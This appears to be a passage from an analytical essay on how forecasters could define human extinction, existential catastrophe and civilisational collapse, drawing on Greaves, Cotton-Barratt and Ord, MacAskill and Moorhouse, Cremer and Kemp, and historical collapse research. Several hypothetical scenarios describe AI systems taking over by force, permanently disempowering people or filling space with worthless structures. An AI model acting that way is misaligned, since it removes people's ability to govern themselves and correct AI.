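Critics also disagree with one another. *The human biological advantage over AI* rejects machine successors on the grounds that they could never feel. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that successionist views spread because thinking about AI progress and its risks is painful, and seeing replacement as heroic or inevitable eases that pain. This explanation could be true even if the successionists were right. *Eigenism* aims to avoid replacement by giving AIs so much shared history with humans that losing us would mean losing part of themselves. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found six speakers who argued that AI would make humans obsolete and become the successor species. It classed them as pessimists, although some of Faggella's guests would presumably have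 welcomed the same prediction.

Evidence about the public is less direct:

- In Elon University's *Public opinion on being human in 2035* (2025), 25% of Americans expected AI to change the essence of being human mostly for the worse and 9% mostly for the better, while 41% expected a fairly equal mixture.
- University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 64.4% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. Slightly more, 65.9%, agreed that it will let humanity push beyond its current limits.
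- In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 41% were concerned that a technology will end the human race on Earth, and 45% were not.
- According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI in August 2026.

These figures suggest that few Americans would welcome an AI successor, but they don't show how many would consider it the end of humanity. Someone could dread being replaced by machines and still regard an uploaded relative as a person, so a useful survey would have to cover replacement and uploading separately.

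### Future B under each condition

The uploads of 2090 meet most of the conditions, partly because the example stipulates that they do. A useful comparison is a harsher version of 2090, in which AI systems designed from scratch take over against most people's wishes and the last humans then die out.

| Condition | Future B: everyone an upload | Designed AI takes over by force |
|---|---|---|
| Causal descent | met | met |
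| Inherited values | met in 2090 | depends on the training |
| Sentience | met | unknown |
| Moral agency | met | depends on the system |
| Consent | met | not met |
| Still part of the Wide Human | unclear | not met, once the machines are self-sufficient |

Descent is the only condition on which these futures don't differ, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone. In 2090 the uploads still have the values they had when they uploaded, but those values could drift later, perhaps quickly if uploads can edit themselves. Even if the uploads were satisfied with their new values, that wouldn't show that the change was an improvement, for the reason Carlsmith gives about the Greeks.

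Future B also differs slightly from what Shiller recommends. The uploads no longer have ageing bodies, but they keep their characters, including any tendency to be cruel or to want what they can't have. He would presumably rather build new minds without these faults. Torres would presumably count Future B as an extinction, even though everyone agreed to it, because a posthuman population has replaced the species within a century.

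Roden's test is difficult to apply because it assumes that part of a network leaves while the rest remains. Early uploads would belong to the Wide Human because they would still rely on biological people to repair their servers. If they became self-sufficient while biological people were still alive, they would have disconnected and become posthuman. But suppose they never separated, and biological people went on doing some of the repairs until the last biological person uploaded. The languages, laws and power stations would still be in use, with uploads in charge. Whether the uploads had left the Wide Human would depend on whether that network can survive without any biological members, and Roden's definition doesn't settle this. He calls biological humans "obligatory" components of technical systems, but only as things currently stand.

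## Deciding whether survival must also be good

In future C, people are comfortable and well fed, but AI systems permanently decide everything. A forecaster who cares only about existence can count this as survival. But many people would consider it a disaster, so a survival probability that includes it could mislead them. Several authors therefore now ask how much value humanity's future has lost instead of whether humanity exists.

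### Disasters that leave people alive

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and watches people so closely that nobody can ever rebel. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano prevents farming for decades and everyone dies. If existential catastrophe just means extinction, it came with the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would rather date it to the takeover, which did most of the damage and after which it was only a matter of time before something killed everyone.

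Greaves lists other futures that worry researchers about as much as extinction does:

- A nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced technology never returns.
- A permanent world tyranny gives most future people very bad lives.
- Climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction come any sooner.

In the climate case, nobody who lives has to be worse off than people today. Only someone who thinks that the absence of extra happy lives is a great loss would consider it as bad as extinction. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to improve the long-term future. Its article *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a stranger case, in which a misaligned AI creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, as we have conserved giant pandas. This would count as survival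 in a forecast about the species.

To cover all these cases, Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not anyone dies. She considers several ways of measuring how bad an event is.

### Value actually lost

One option is to count the value that an event actually destroys. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of that value.

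Nobody could apply this definition with certainty at the time. A world dictatorship might look permanent in 2100 but collapse in 2140, in which case most of the value would not have been lost. A forecaster who used the definition for a question about 2100 might have to leave the question open for thousands of years.

Another difficulty is that trivial acts can have enormous effects by changing who is later born. Suppose that helping someone across the road leads, a century later, to a permanent tyranny. Helping that person would then count as an existential catastrophe. Since nobody could have known to avoid it, Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", though not clearly wrong.

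If we counted only the harm that is part of the event itself, as we do with the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami, we would exclude the standard examples of existential catastrophe, because nearly all the loss from a permanent tyranny falls on later centuries. Greaves suggests that we could instead require the loss to be reasonably predictable, but she thinks that it is then more natural to talk about expected value.

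### Expected value lost

Expected value is an average of how good the possible futures are, weighted by how likely each one is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed in 2015 that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves makes this precise with an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if and only if

E(V, p) − E(V, p_C) > α × (E(V, p) − E(V, p_X))

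The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the value of a whole possible history of the world.
- p is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports, for a particular evaluator at a particular time.
- E(V, p) is the expected value of the world given those probabilities.
- p_C is the same set of probabilities, adjusted for the supposition that C happens.
- X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and p_X is the set of probabilities adjusted for that.
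- α (alpha) is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves says that it might be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

The left side is how much expected value falls if C happens, and the bracket on the right is how much it would fall if humanity went extinct. If α is one half, C is an existential catastrophe when it is more than half as bad as extinction.

Greaves admits that the choice of the threshold α is somewhat arbitrary, but thinks this is appropriate because the concept is also vague. That is reasonable for a philosophical definition, but a forecaster has to choose a figure. An event that destroys 70% of the future's expected value is an existential catastrophe under one of her two suggested thresholds but not the other.

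### The case of Secret Lock-in

The inequality also needs a rule for adjusting the probabilities when we suppose that C happens. Greaves compares two such rules using a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, advanced AI has made the regime permanent, but only the regime's inner circle knows. What if everyone else finds out?

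Conditioning means treating the discovery as evidence about what the world is like. Suppose people thought the regime had a 10% chance of being permanent, and that the future is worth 0 if the regime is permanent and 100 if it isn't. Expected value before the discovery is 90. If the discovery makes them 99% sure that the regime is permanent, expected value falls to 1. Under conditioning, the discovery is therefore an existential catastrophe.

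In counterfactual imaging, we work out what would follow if people made the discovery, holding fixed everything before it. Finding evidence that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so there is still a 10% chance that the regime is permanent and people have found out, and a 90% chance that it isn't and they have found misleading evidence. Expected value is still 90, so the discovery is not a catastrophe, although the takeover was.

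Greaves prefers imaging because it separates causing a disaster from learning about one, but says that someone could reasonably accept conditioning's verdict, which wouldn't lead anyone to waste resources on preventing discoveries. The difference does matter for a forecast with dates. If the takeover happened in 2095 and people learned in 2105 that it was permanent, conditioning would put an existential catastrophe in the twenty-second century even though nothing got worse then.

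A related problem arises when people judge a catastrophe in hindsight. If a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and everyone has known this ever since, an evaluator in 2023 already takes it into account. Supposing that it happened doesn't change their assessment, so relative to 2023 it isn't an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging it by the evidence available before it began. Someone deciding in 2100 whether a catastrophe has occurred would need to do the same, and whoever writes the question would have to specify whose evidence counts and from what date.

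Objective chances would avoid some of this, because the chance that a regime will last can be close to 100% even if nobody knows it. Greaves means the kind of chance President Kennedy was talking about when he put the risk of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. But the chance may differ depending on whether the world is described at the level of chemistry, psychology or political science. She finds it unclear which level should count, and leans towards probabilities based on evidence.

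### What "potential" could mean

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe by the destruction of potential. Greaves considers three readings of the word.

The most obvious reading of humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. Her counterexample is "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will last until humanity dies out unless people overthrow it, which has about a 1% chance of happening. The best possible future is as good as it was before, because people might escape and then do everything they would otherwise have done. On this reading, humanity has lost no potential. Yet if the future under the regime is worth nothing and escape would restore a future worth 100, the expected value of the future has fallen to 1.

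Another problem with this reading is that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. We could exclude such possibilities as unrealistic, but Greaves points out that "realistic" has to be understood in terms of probability, which leads back to the expected-value reading she recommends.

Ord has also considered a third reading, on which potential is how well things would be expected to go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this reading because in many existential catastrophes we don't expect humanity to follow anything like that course. A dictator could free everyone tomorrow, so a world under a permanent dictatorship would have lost little potential in this sense.

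Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already used the example of a regime with a slight chance of escape to show that "potential isn't binary". They count two existential catastrophes if people enter such a regime and the hope of escape later disappears, because each event greatly reduces expected value. They call an escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value. Under these definitions, a forecaster estimating the probability of at least one existential catastrophe by 2100 would have to include histories in which people had fully recovered by then. Greaves's preferred definition excludes some of these histories because it requires a permanent loss.

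### Future C valued at 40 and at 80

Suppose that the expected value of the future is now 100, extinction is worth 0, and α is one half. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it reduces expected value by more than 50. Two evaluators agree on every detail of future C, which would be stable, comfortable and static. One values it at 40, because she thinks that governing ourselves and making discoveries are most of what makes our future worth having. The other values it at 80, because he thinks that happy lives matter most. Ending up in C is therefore an existential catastrophe by her valuation, with a loss of 60, but not by his, with a loss of 20.

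These numbers need not be arbitrary, because they can be defined by the gambles an evaluator would accept. *No Easy Eutopia* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) defines quantities of value this way. If future C is worth 40 to an evaluator, she is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of keeping our present prospects and a 60% chance of painless extinction. If she would rather have future C for certain, she values it at more than 40.

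The threshold also matters. If α is 90%, a loss of 60 is too small for either evaluator to call future C an existential catastrophe.

Less obviously, the result also depends on how likely the evaluator already thinks future C is. Suppose she believes the only possible futures are future C, worth 40, and one in which people keep control, worth 100. If she gives future C a 30% chance, expected value is 82. Future C would reduce it by 42, just over half, so she reports a 30% risk of existential catastrophe. If she becomes more pessimistic and gives future C a 40% chance, expected value falls to 76. Future C would now reduce it by 36, less than half, so she reports no risk.

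Greaves recognises that an outcome we already expect can't reduce expected value by much. But in a published forecast, it is a serious defect if the reported risk can fall to zero because the bad outcome has become more likely. A forecaster can avoid this by comparing future C with one specified future, such as the one where people keep control, instead of with the average of all possible futures.

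### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse treat survival and the quality of the future as separate quantities, rather than combining them in one threshold. Their essay series, which begins with Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), defines Surviving as the probability that humanity avoids a near-term catastrophe, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. It defines Flourishing as how good the future will be if humanity avoids one.

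The technical supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), defines survival more exactly. It gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 100%, where the best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well an evaluator thinks things could go. It counts humanity as surviving this century if nothing happens by 2100 that essentially guarantees a future with a value within 0.1 percentage points of 0.

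The expected value of the future is the chance of surviving times the value if we survive, plus the chance of not surviving times the value if we don't. By definition, the value if we don't survive is close to 0, so the second part drops out. The supplement also assumes that we can't affect the chance of surviving in later centuries, and removes it as a constant. That leaves

expected value ≈ S × F

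where S is the probability of surviving this century and F is the expected value of the future if humanity survives both this century and later ones.

MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival (S) and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one (F), which are close to his own views. Expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Eliminating every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making any surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating all the risk to survival. With S at 95% and F at 5%, the gain from making the future as good as possible is 361 times the gain from eliminating the risk. The series concludes only that the two goals are of roughly similar priority, because flourishing is probably harder to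 influence.

To explain why F could be so low, *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with no war and hardly any suffering, and argues that even this could fall far short of the ideal. A galaxy of flourishing lives might be billions of times more valuable than one solar system of them. People might also be wrong about what makes a life go well, or about how to treat digital minds, without ever noticing. The essay suggests that value may be the product of many factors, so one low factor would greatly reduce the total. If there were five factors and each reached 60% of its ideal level, the product would be about 8% of the ideal.

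MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this argument has a counterintuitive implication. Given how they define quantities of value, if a wonderful world has only a tenth of the value of the best one, we should give it up for a gamble with an 11% chance of the best and an 89% chance of extinction. Few people would accept that. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* grants that, by common-sense intuition, no future is good enough to justify giving up the common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of it. An F of 10% is therefore a philosophical conclusion that many readers will reject, and a forecaster who publishes it should keep it clearly separate from the survival probability.

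*Beyond Existential Risk* has an example of why it helps to assess survival separately from how good the future would be. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Someone who looked only at survival would choose the government, because they would count the gain of 1 from safety but miss the loss of 5 from the worse society.

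One drawback is that "surviving" no longer means what most people would expect, because the 0.1-point threshold is so low that many grim futures pass it. The plain definition lists permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe, yet under the exact definition future C counts as survival for anyone who thinks it worth even 1% of the best feasible future. Greaves's test is much stricter. If S is 80% and F is 10%, expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. With α at one half, a permanent future worth 2% is then an existential catastrophe by her test but counts as survival under the exact definition.

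Futures that are worse than extinction also count as survival under the exact definition, because their value isn't near 0. This problem comes up in the supplement's discussion of aliens. If an AI took over and filled space with worthless structures, it might displace aliens who would have used the resources well. Life from Earth would then have a very bad effect, and the takeover would technically count as survival. To address this, the supplement measures value from a different baseline, the one in which such an AI takes over.

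It also notes that a pandemic could kill every human and still leave a good chance of "survival", because another species might later develop a civilisation. S could therefore be higher or lower than the probability that people will be alive in 2100.

S and F aren't independent, either. In the supplement's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10%. But if we learn that our efforts have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, and F falls to 1.9%. A forecaster who changes one of the two figures may therefore have to change the other.

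### Cremer and Kemp on whose values count

Cremer and Kemp, who both worked at institutes that study existential risk, make the most sustained criticism of value-based definitions. *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that the field's main definitions depend on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three, though they acknowledge that unpopularity doesn't make a view false.

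Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's classification counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, so it puts this future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would presumably find that bizarre.

Bostrom could reply that two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. Greaves has a better reply, because her inequality doesn't mention technology. Someone who values equality and sustainability above everything else might rate the billion-year future at 100 or more, and for that person it would not be a catastrophe. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for Bostrom's definition than for hers.

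But Cremer and Kemp also criticise the more abstract definitions, arguing that leaving "value" and "potential" undefined can hide an author's values without removing them. Ord's definition looks neutral, yet *The Precipice* discusses settling the stars at length and treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe. Someone who cared most about virtue or freedom might not see why either should matter so much. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's openness about his transhumanism, because readers can at least see what they are rejecting.

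Cremer and Kemp also find Ord's plan for humanity circular. Ord wants us to reduce existential risk to a very low level and only then hold a "Long Reflection" about what our potential is. But we can't tell whether the risk is low until we know what would count as destroying our potential. Cremer and Kemp recognise one answer to this, which is that some events, such as an asteroid strike, would remove good options on almost any view. That answer works for extinction and perhaps for the worst dystopias, but not for future C, because people disagree about whether the option it removes was worth much.

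Their last complaint is that these definitions are too vague for a risk assessment that others could repeat, because they don't specify how much value must be lost or how likely the loss must be to last. Greaves's α and explicit probabilities partly answer this by making the calculation repeatable for one evaluator, but an evaluator with different values will still get a different answer.

Cremer and Kemp propose that one group of researchers study how likely extinctions and global catastrophes are, while philosophers separately study how bad extinction is and which kinds of society are worth having. They repeat the proposal in a later version of *Democratising Risk*, published as a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), and say that defining existential risk by lost value "invariably" ties the field to one group's values. A forecaster can divide the work this way without sharing Cremer and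 Kemp's opinion of transhumanism.

### If extinction is not very bad

Greaves's yardstick works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which she says is controversial. That claim follows easily from the view that a population's goodness is the sum of everyone's well-being. It is less clear on views that count an outcome as bad only if it is bad for someone, since people who never exist can't be worse off for it. People who give much more weight to suffering than to happiness may also doubt it. Others think that humans harm animals so much that an early extinction would be an improvement.

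For evaluators like these, the inequality gives strange results. Suppose someone thinks the expected value of the future is −20 because of the suffering in it, while extinction is worth 0. The bracket on the right is then −20, and half of that is −10. An event that makes no difference causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −10, so it qualifies as an existential catastrophe. Extinction would cause a loss of −20 (a gain of 20), so it doesn't qualify.

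Greaves says that people who welcome extinction would still have a use for the concept, since most of them would agree that a permanent tyranny is terrible. But they would need a different way to measure catastrophes. Those who welcome extinction because of the treatment of animals could measure catastrophes against the value of human lives alone. She leaves open what people with other reasons should do. The S × F model has the same limitation, because it assumes that F is positive and therefore that survival is worth having.

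None of this affects an estimate of the probability that people will exist. Someone who would be glad to see humanity end can estimate the chance of that as well as anyone else.

### Definitions without value judgements

Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts. Of the definitions she considers, only those based on premature extinction qualify. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have suggested to her that a descriptive definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages, because scientists in some fields avoid evaluative language and people with different values might find the concept easier to discuss.

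Greaves isn't persuaded by either reason. Scientists could let values guide which events they choose to study, and then study those events in neutral terms. As for disagreement, people who share a descriptive definition will agree about which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are. If they share an evaluative definition instead, they will disagree about which events qualify, though they will agree that existential catastrophes are terrible. Greaves doesn't think either disagreement is clearly easier to discuss.

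A descriptive definition is more useful for forecasting, because people who disagree about how bad an event would be can still estimate its probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves advise saying "extinction risk" wherever that term will do.

A useful compromise between the two kinds of definition, as Greaves points out, is to start with an evaluative definition and add descriptive conditions that pick out the cases we think important. Her example is the condition that the loss be permanent. If a powerful sadist created more tortured people this century than we expect to live after 2200, and things then returned to normal, this could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. But it is nothing like the disasters researchers worry about, and requiring permanence excludes it.

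Each condition added to a definition makes it more informative but less general, and depends on the author's beliefs about which cases matter. Someone who thinks brief but enormous suffering is a real danger wouldn't want the permanence condition. Still, two forecasters with opposite values could both try to predict whether "people have permanently lost the means to overrule AI systems", but not whether "the future has lost most of its value".

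*Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name Dichotomy for the claim that almost all possible futures are either very good or nearly worthless. If Dichotomy were true, few futures would fall near the threshold, so setting α at 50% or 90% would hardly change the result. Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when futures divide in roughly this way. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that they probably don't, partly because different groups may control different shares of the universe's resources and use them more or less well. Even if Dichotomy were true, people with different values could disagree about whether future C is very good or nearly worthless.

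### The same beliefs and three forecasts

Suppose three forecasters all accept the made-up probabilities for 2100 given at the beginning and treat each outcome as permanent. They all apply Greaves's test with α set to one half, and differ only in what they value.

| Future in 2100 | Probability | Value to someone who prizes self-government | Value to someone who prizes happy lives | Value to someone who prizes human bodies |
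|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster kills everyone | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone an upload | 15% | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| People live on, AI runs everything | 30% | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| People run their own affairs | 50% | 140 | 116 | 152 |
| Expected value | | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probability of existential catastrophe | | 35% | 5% | 20% |

The highest estimate is seven times the lowest, although the three agree completely about what is likely to happen. New evidence about AI or pandemics therefore wouldn't bring their estimates closer together. If a website published only their average, 20%, readers couldn't tell that most of the spread came from ethical disagreement.

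They could avoid this by publishing only the probability column and letting readers supply the values. Readers who think future C is a catastrophe can then add its 30% to the 5% for extinction. Forecasters who also want to say how good the future will be can give a separate figure for that, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do, and state the values behind it.

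## Telling the collapse of a civilisation from its transformation

The 3,000 survivors in future A are still human, and they can still reason and bring up children. It is harder to say whether their civilisation has survived, because writers use "civilisation" for at least four things: a complex political order, a shared culture, a network of cities, and the ability to sustain certain technologies. A civilisation can collapse in one of these senses but not in another.

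### Four meanings of "civilisation"

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Tainter (1988) treats civilisation as the culture of a complex society, so it lasts only as long as the complexity does. A society collapses when it undergoes "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Established" means that the society had held that level, or been moving towards it, for more than one or two generations, so Tainter regards the end of Charlemagne's empire as a failed attempt at empire-building rather than a collapse. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and slower or smaller losses count as decline. The usual signs of collapse are weaker central control, less specialised work, less trade, fewer monuments and smaller political units. A farming village can also collapse if its people go back to foraging.

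According to Tainter, the historian Arnold Toynbee saw a civilisation as a tradition of art, literature and thought that usually outlives the states within it. Tainter finds this too vague and thinks it invites value judgements, because people tend to call a society civilised when it resembles their own. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin also pointed out that much of a culture carries over when a civilisation supposedly dies, which makes the death hard to date. A forecaster therefore has good reason to avoid the cultural definition, but a political definition can miss important cultural development, as Tainter's own account of China shows. The Western Chou kingdom fell in 771 BC, and nobody reunified China until 221 BC. Confucius and the rival schools of classical philosophy date from the centuries in between, so much of what people now call Chinese civilisation took shape during a political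 collapse.

Wilkinson's *Cores, Peripheries, and Civilizations* defines a civilisation as a network of cities and states that fight and ally with one another and hardly need to consider outsiders. Its members need not share a language or religion. Wilkinson counts fourteen civilisations in history. In about 1500 BC the Egyptian and Mesopotamian networks joined to form "Central civilisation", which gradually absorbed most of the others and now covers the world. Greece and Rome were phases of it. Of the thirteen civilisations that have ended, two merged, Central civilisation engulfed ten, and only the Mississippian civilisation of North America was destroyed, perhaps by disease. Wilkinson concludes that civilisations "almost never fall", but the ten that were engulfed include those of Mexico and Peru, in about 1520 and 1530, so engulfment can mean conquest.

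Ord and MacAskill focus more on what people can still do. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill defines collapse as losing the ability to make most industrial and later technology. By that standard, no society before about 1800 could have collapsed, because none had that ability. In *The Precipice*, Ord is mainly concerned with a much more severe collapse, to life without agriculture.

These definitions give very different results for the two halves of the Roman Empire:

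| What has to survive | Western Roman Empire | Byzantine (eastern) Empire |
|---|---|---|
| Political complexity (Tainter) | collapsed by 476 | never collapsed |
| Shared culture (Toynbee) | historians disagree | ruined by a war of 977–1019 |
| Network of cities (Wilkinson) | still exists | still exists |
| Agriculture (Ord) | never lost | never lost |

Toynbee argued that the war used up the Byzantine empire's recruits, which led to its defeat by the Seljuk Turks in 1071 and the conversion of Anatolia to Islam. But the Byzantine state lasted until 1453. Even 476, when a Germanic commander deposed the last western emperor, fits Tainter's rule imperfectly. Tainter says the west's steep decline began after the empire divided in 395, and eighty-one years is a long time for a "rapid" loss.

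### Did Roman civilisation end or change?

Since Peter Brown published *The World of Late Antiquity* in 1971, many historians of the later Roman world have often described the period from about 200 to 800 as one of continuity and gradual change rather than as a fall. Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *The Fall of the Roman Empire; The Fall of Rome* (2005) compares Brown's book with the start of the Reformation, and the resistance that grew up in the 1990s with the Counter-Reformation.

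Ward-Perkins opposes the transformation view in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, arguing that people in the west fell back to a standard of living typical of prehistoric times. Much of his evidence is pottery, because it survives well and archaeologists can date it and trace its origin. An extract published by Oxford University Press as *The Fall of Rome* (2005) describes a peasant in northern Italy who might eat off plates from near Naples, store liquids in a jar from North Africa and sleep under a tiled roof. Roman pottery was well made and standardised, it travelled hundreds of miles, and even the poor could get it. The west did not reach this level again until perhaps the fourteenth century, some 800 years later.

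Other evidence is consistent with the pottery. Tiled roofs disappeared and people almost stopped using coins in daily life, according to BookPage's review of the book. A review on Econlib describes Monte Testaccio, a hill in Rome made of the remains of 53 million jars, most of which had held imported olive oil. The hill gives a sense of how much trade there was to lose. Ward-Perkins concludes that the change was "no mere transformation" and can reasonably be called "the end of a civilization".

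Part of this dispute is about facts. Excavation can show where, when and how far trade and building declined. Garrick-Mason's *Spectator* review says Ward-Perkins finds the economy prosperous until the end of the fourth century, and for much longer in Asia Minor. If so, the western empire had not been decaying for generations before the invasions. Whether the change was "essentially painless", as Ward-Perkins says his opponents believe, is also a factual question, and the loss of roofs and coins is evidence against this.

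Pottery is weaker evidence of how well people lived. A peasant who no longer paid Roman taxes might have eaten better even if his pottery was worse. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes a calculation that wealth inequality in the late western empire was three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. It adds that some state collapses left most people more prosperous.

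The rest of the dispute, as with the Neanderthals, is about what counts as survival. A historian who considers Christianity, Latin and Roman law the core of Roman civilisation could accept all of Ward-Perkins's evidence and still say that the civilisation changed and survived. Ward-Perkins could reply that it ended because ordinary people lost the goods a complex economy had provided.

The same dispute arises over the Maya, whose classic period ended between 900 and 1000. In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo observe that both sides accept that the class of warring divine kings largely disappeared, but disagree about whether that was a collapse. They propose instead that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet most people's basic needs and can't easily regain it. By this test, the Maya collapsed if their population shrank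 through famine and war, but adapted if most people left for better opportunities. An advantage of this test is that skeletons and settlement records could help resolve what is otherwise an argument about words. A definition based on the loss of political structure also seems to count the break-up of the colonial empires as a collapse, which this test avoids.

### Whether states become more fragile with age

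In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues tested whether states become more likely to end as they get older. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. Their main dataset, MOROS, contained 324 premodern states, and they also used 291 from Seshat, a databank of historical societies.

If a state's risk of ending did not depend on its age, the share of states surviving after *t* years would be exp(−λ*t*), where λ is the constant yearly risk. At a risk of 0.5% a year, about 61% of states would last 100 years and 37% would last 200. An earlier study of 42 empires found this pattern. In the larger datasets, however, far fewer states ended young than the formula predicts, and the most common lifespan was around 200 years. Of the models Scheffer and his co-authors compared, the best fit had a risk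 that starts low, rises steeply for about two centuries and then levels off.

A state's risk is higher at 200 years than when it is new, but no higher at 600 years than at 200, so "shelf life" is a misleading description of the result. According to the summary of *The vulnerability of aging states*, this levelling off allowed some states to persist for millennia.

There is another possible explanation for the shortage of early endings. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, suggests that short-lived states may be missing from the records. They left fewer traces, and historians may class them as uprisings. Seshat's researchers also sampled mostly at hundred-year intervals, so they could easily miss a state that began and ended within a century. Wand assumed that the risk of ending never changes but that the chance of a state entering the data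 rises with its lifespan. The number of recorded states with lifespan *t* is then proportional to

exp(−λₛ*t*) × (1 − exp(−λₚ*t*))

where λₛ is the yearly risk of ending and λₚ controls how quickly the chance of inclusion rises. If λₚ were 1% a year, for example, a state that lasted ten years would have about a 10% chance of being in the data, and one that lasted 300 years would have a 95% chance.

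This model fits the MOROS data almost exactly as well as the ageing model does, and the Seshat data only slightly less well. Wand doesn't claim to have refuted the original finding. But we would see lifespans cluster around 200 years if states aged, or if they didn't and historians overlooked the ones that died young.

### What counted as the end of a state

The result also depends on what the researchers treated as an ending. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) defines a state as a set of central institutions that impose rules on the people of a territory and extract resources from them by coercion. A state's start and end are the rough dates when its form, function or sovereignty changed significantly. Kemp used no numerical thresholds and mostly followed the periods that experts already use. An ending can therefore be the loss of a society's whole political and economic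 order, but also Rome's change from a republic to an empire or a coup that gave China a new dynasty.

Kemp left out thirty cases because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. The dataset therefore omits several of the most famous collapses, such as those of the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Minoan Crete. It also contains many events that few people would call collapses.

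The Cambridge research centre CSER, which hosts the dataset, describes a stricter version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Under the looser rule, Rome could have two endings, one after about 480 years as a republic and another after about 500 years as an empire in the west. Under the stricter rule, it has one, after about 980 years. Combining entries lowers the average risk, because the same centuries contain fewer endings. It could also change how risk varies with age. For instance, quarrels among heirs might weaken a dynasty after two centuries without endangering the state it governs. CSER rightly advises researchers to run their analysis on every version.

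The stricter rule still leaves room for argument. Crusaders captured Constantinople in 1204, and the Byzantines didn't retake it until 1261. That 57-year gap is well over the limit, but a Byzantine government in exile survived at Nicaea, and whoever applies the rule has to decide whether it was the same state.

Studies that count different events or use different samples find different patterns of risk over time. *Cliophysics* studied changes of political system and found that in some African countries the risk was high just after a system began, then steady, then higher again. That is nearly the opposite of what Scheffer and his co-authors found for young states, although the two studies differ in the countries and periods they cover as well as in how they code events. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a computer simulation of the Old World, 30% of states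 collapsed from internal pressures and their neighbours annexed the rest. If real history was similar, most endings in a list of states were conquests, and many conquered people kept their farms, towns and languages.

The ageing curve therefore describes the risk that one government or political order gives way to another, and a forecaster shouldn't use it to estimate how likely civilisation is to end. Tim Lenton, who co-wrote the paper, told the University of Exeter that some societies came through their crises and lived much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". A strict enough coding of political form would record such a society as having ended when it reinvented itself.

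### Why recovery matters so much to longtermists

The EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* defines collapse as a drastic fall in population or complexity "across essentially the entire world" for an extended period. The fall of the western Roman Empire doesn't qualify, because it was regional. Ord classifies a worldwide collapse as an existential catastrophe only if civilisation can never recover.

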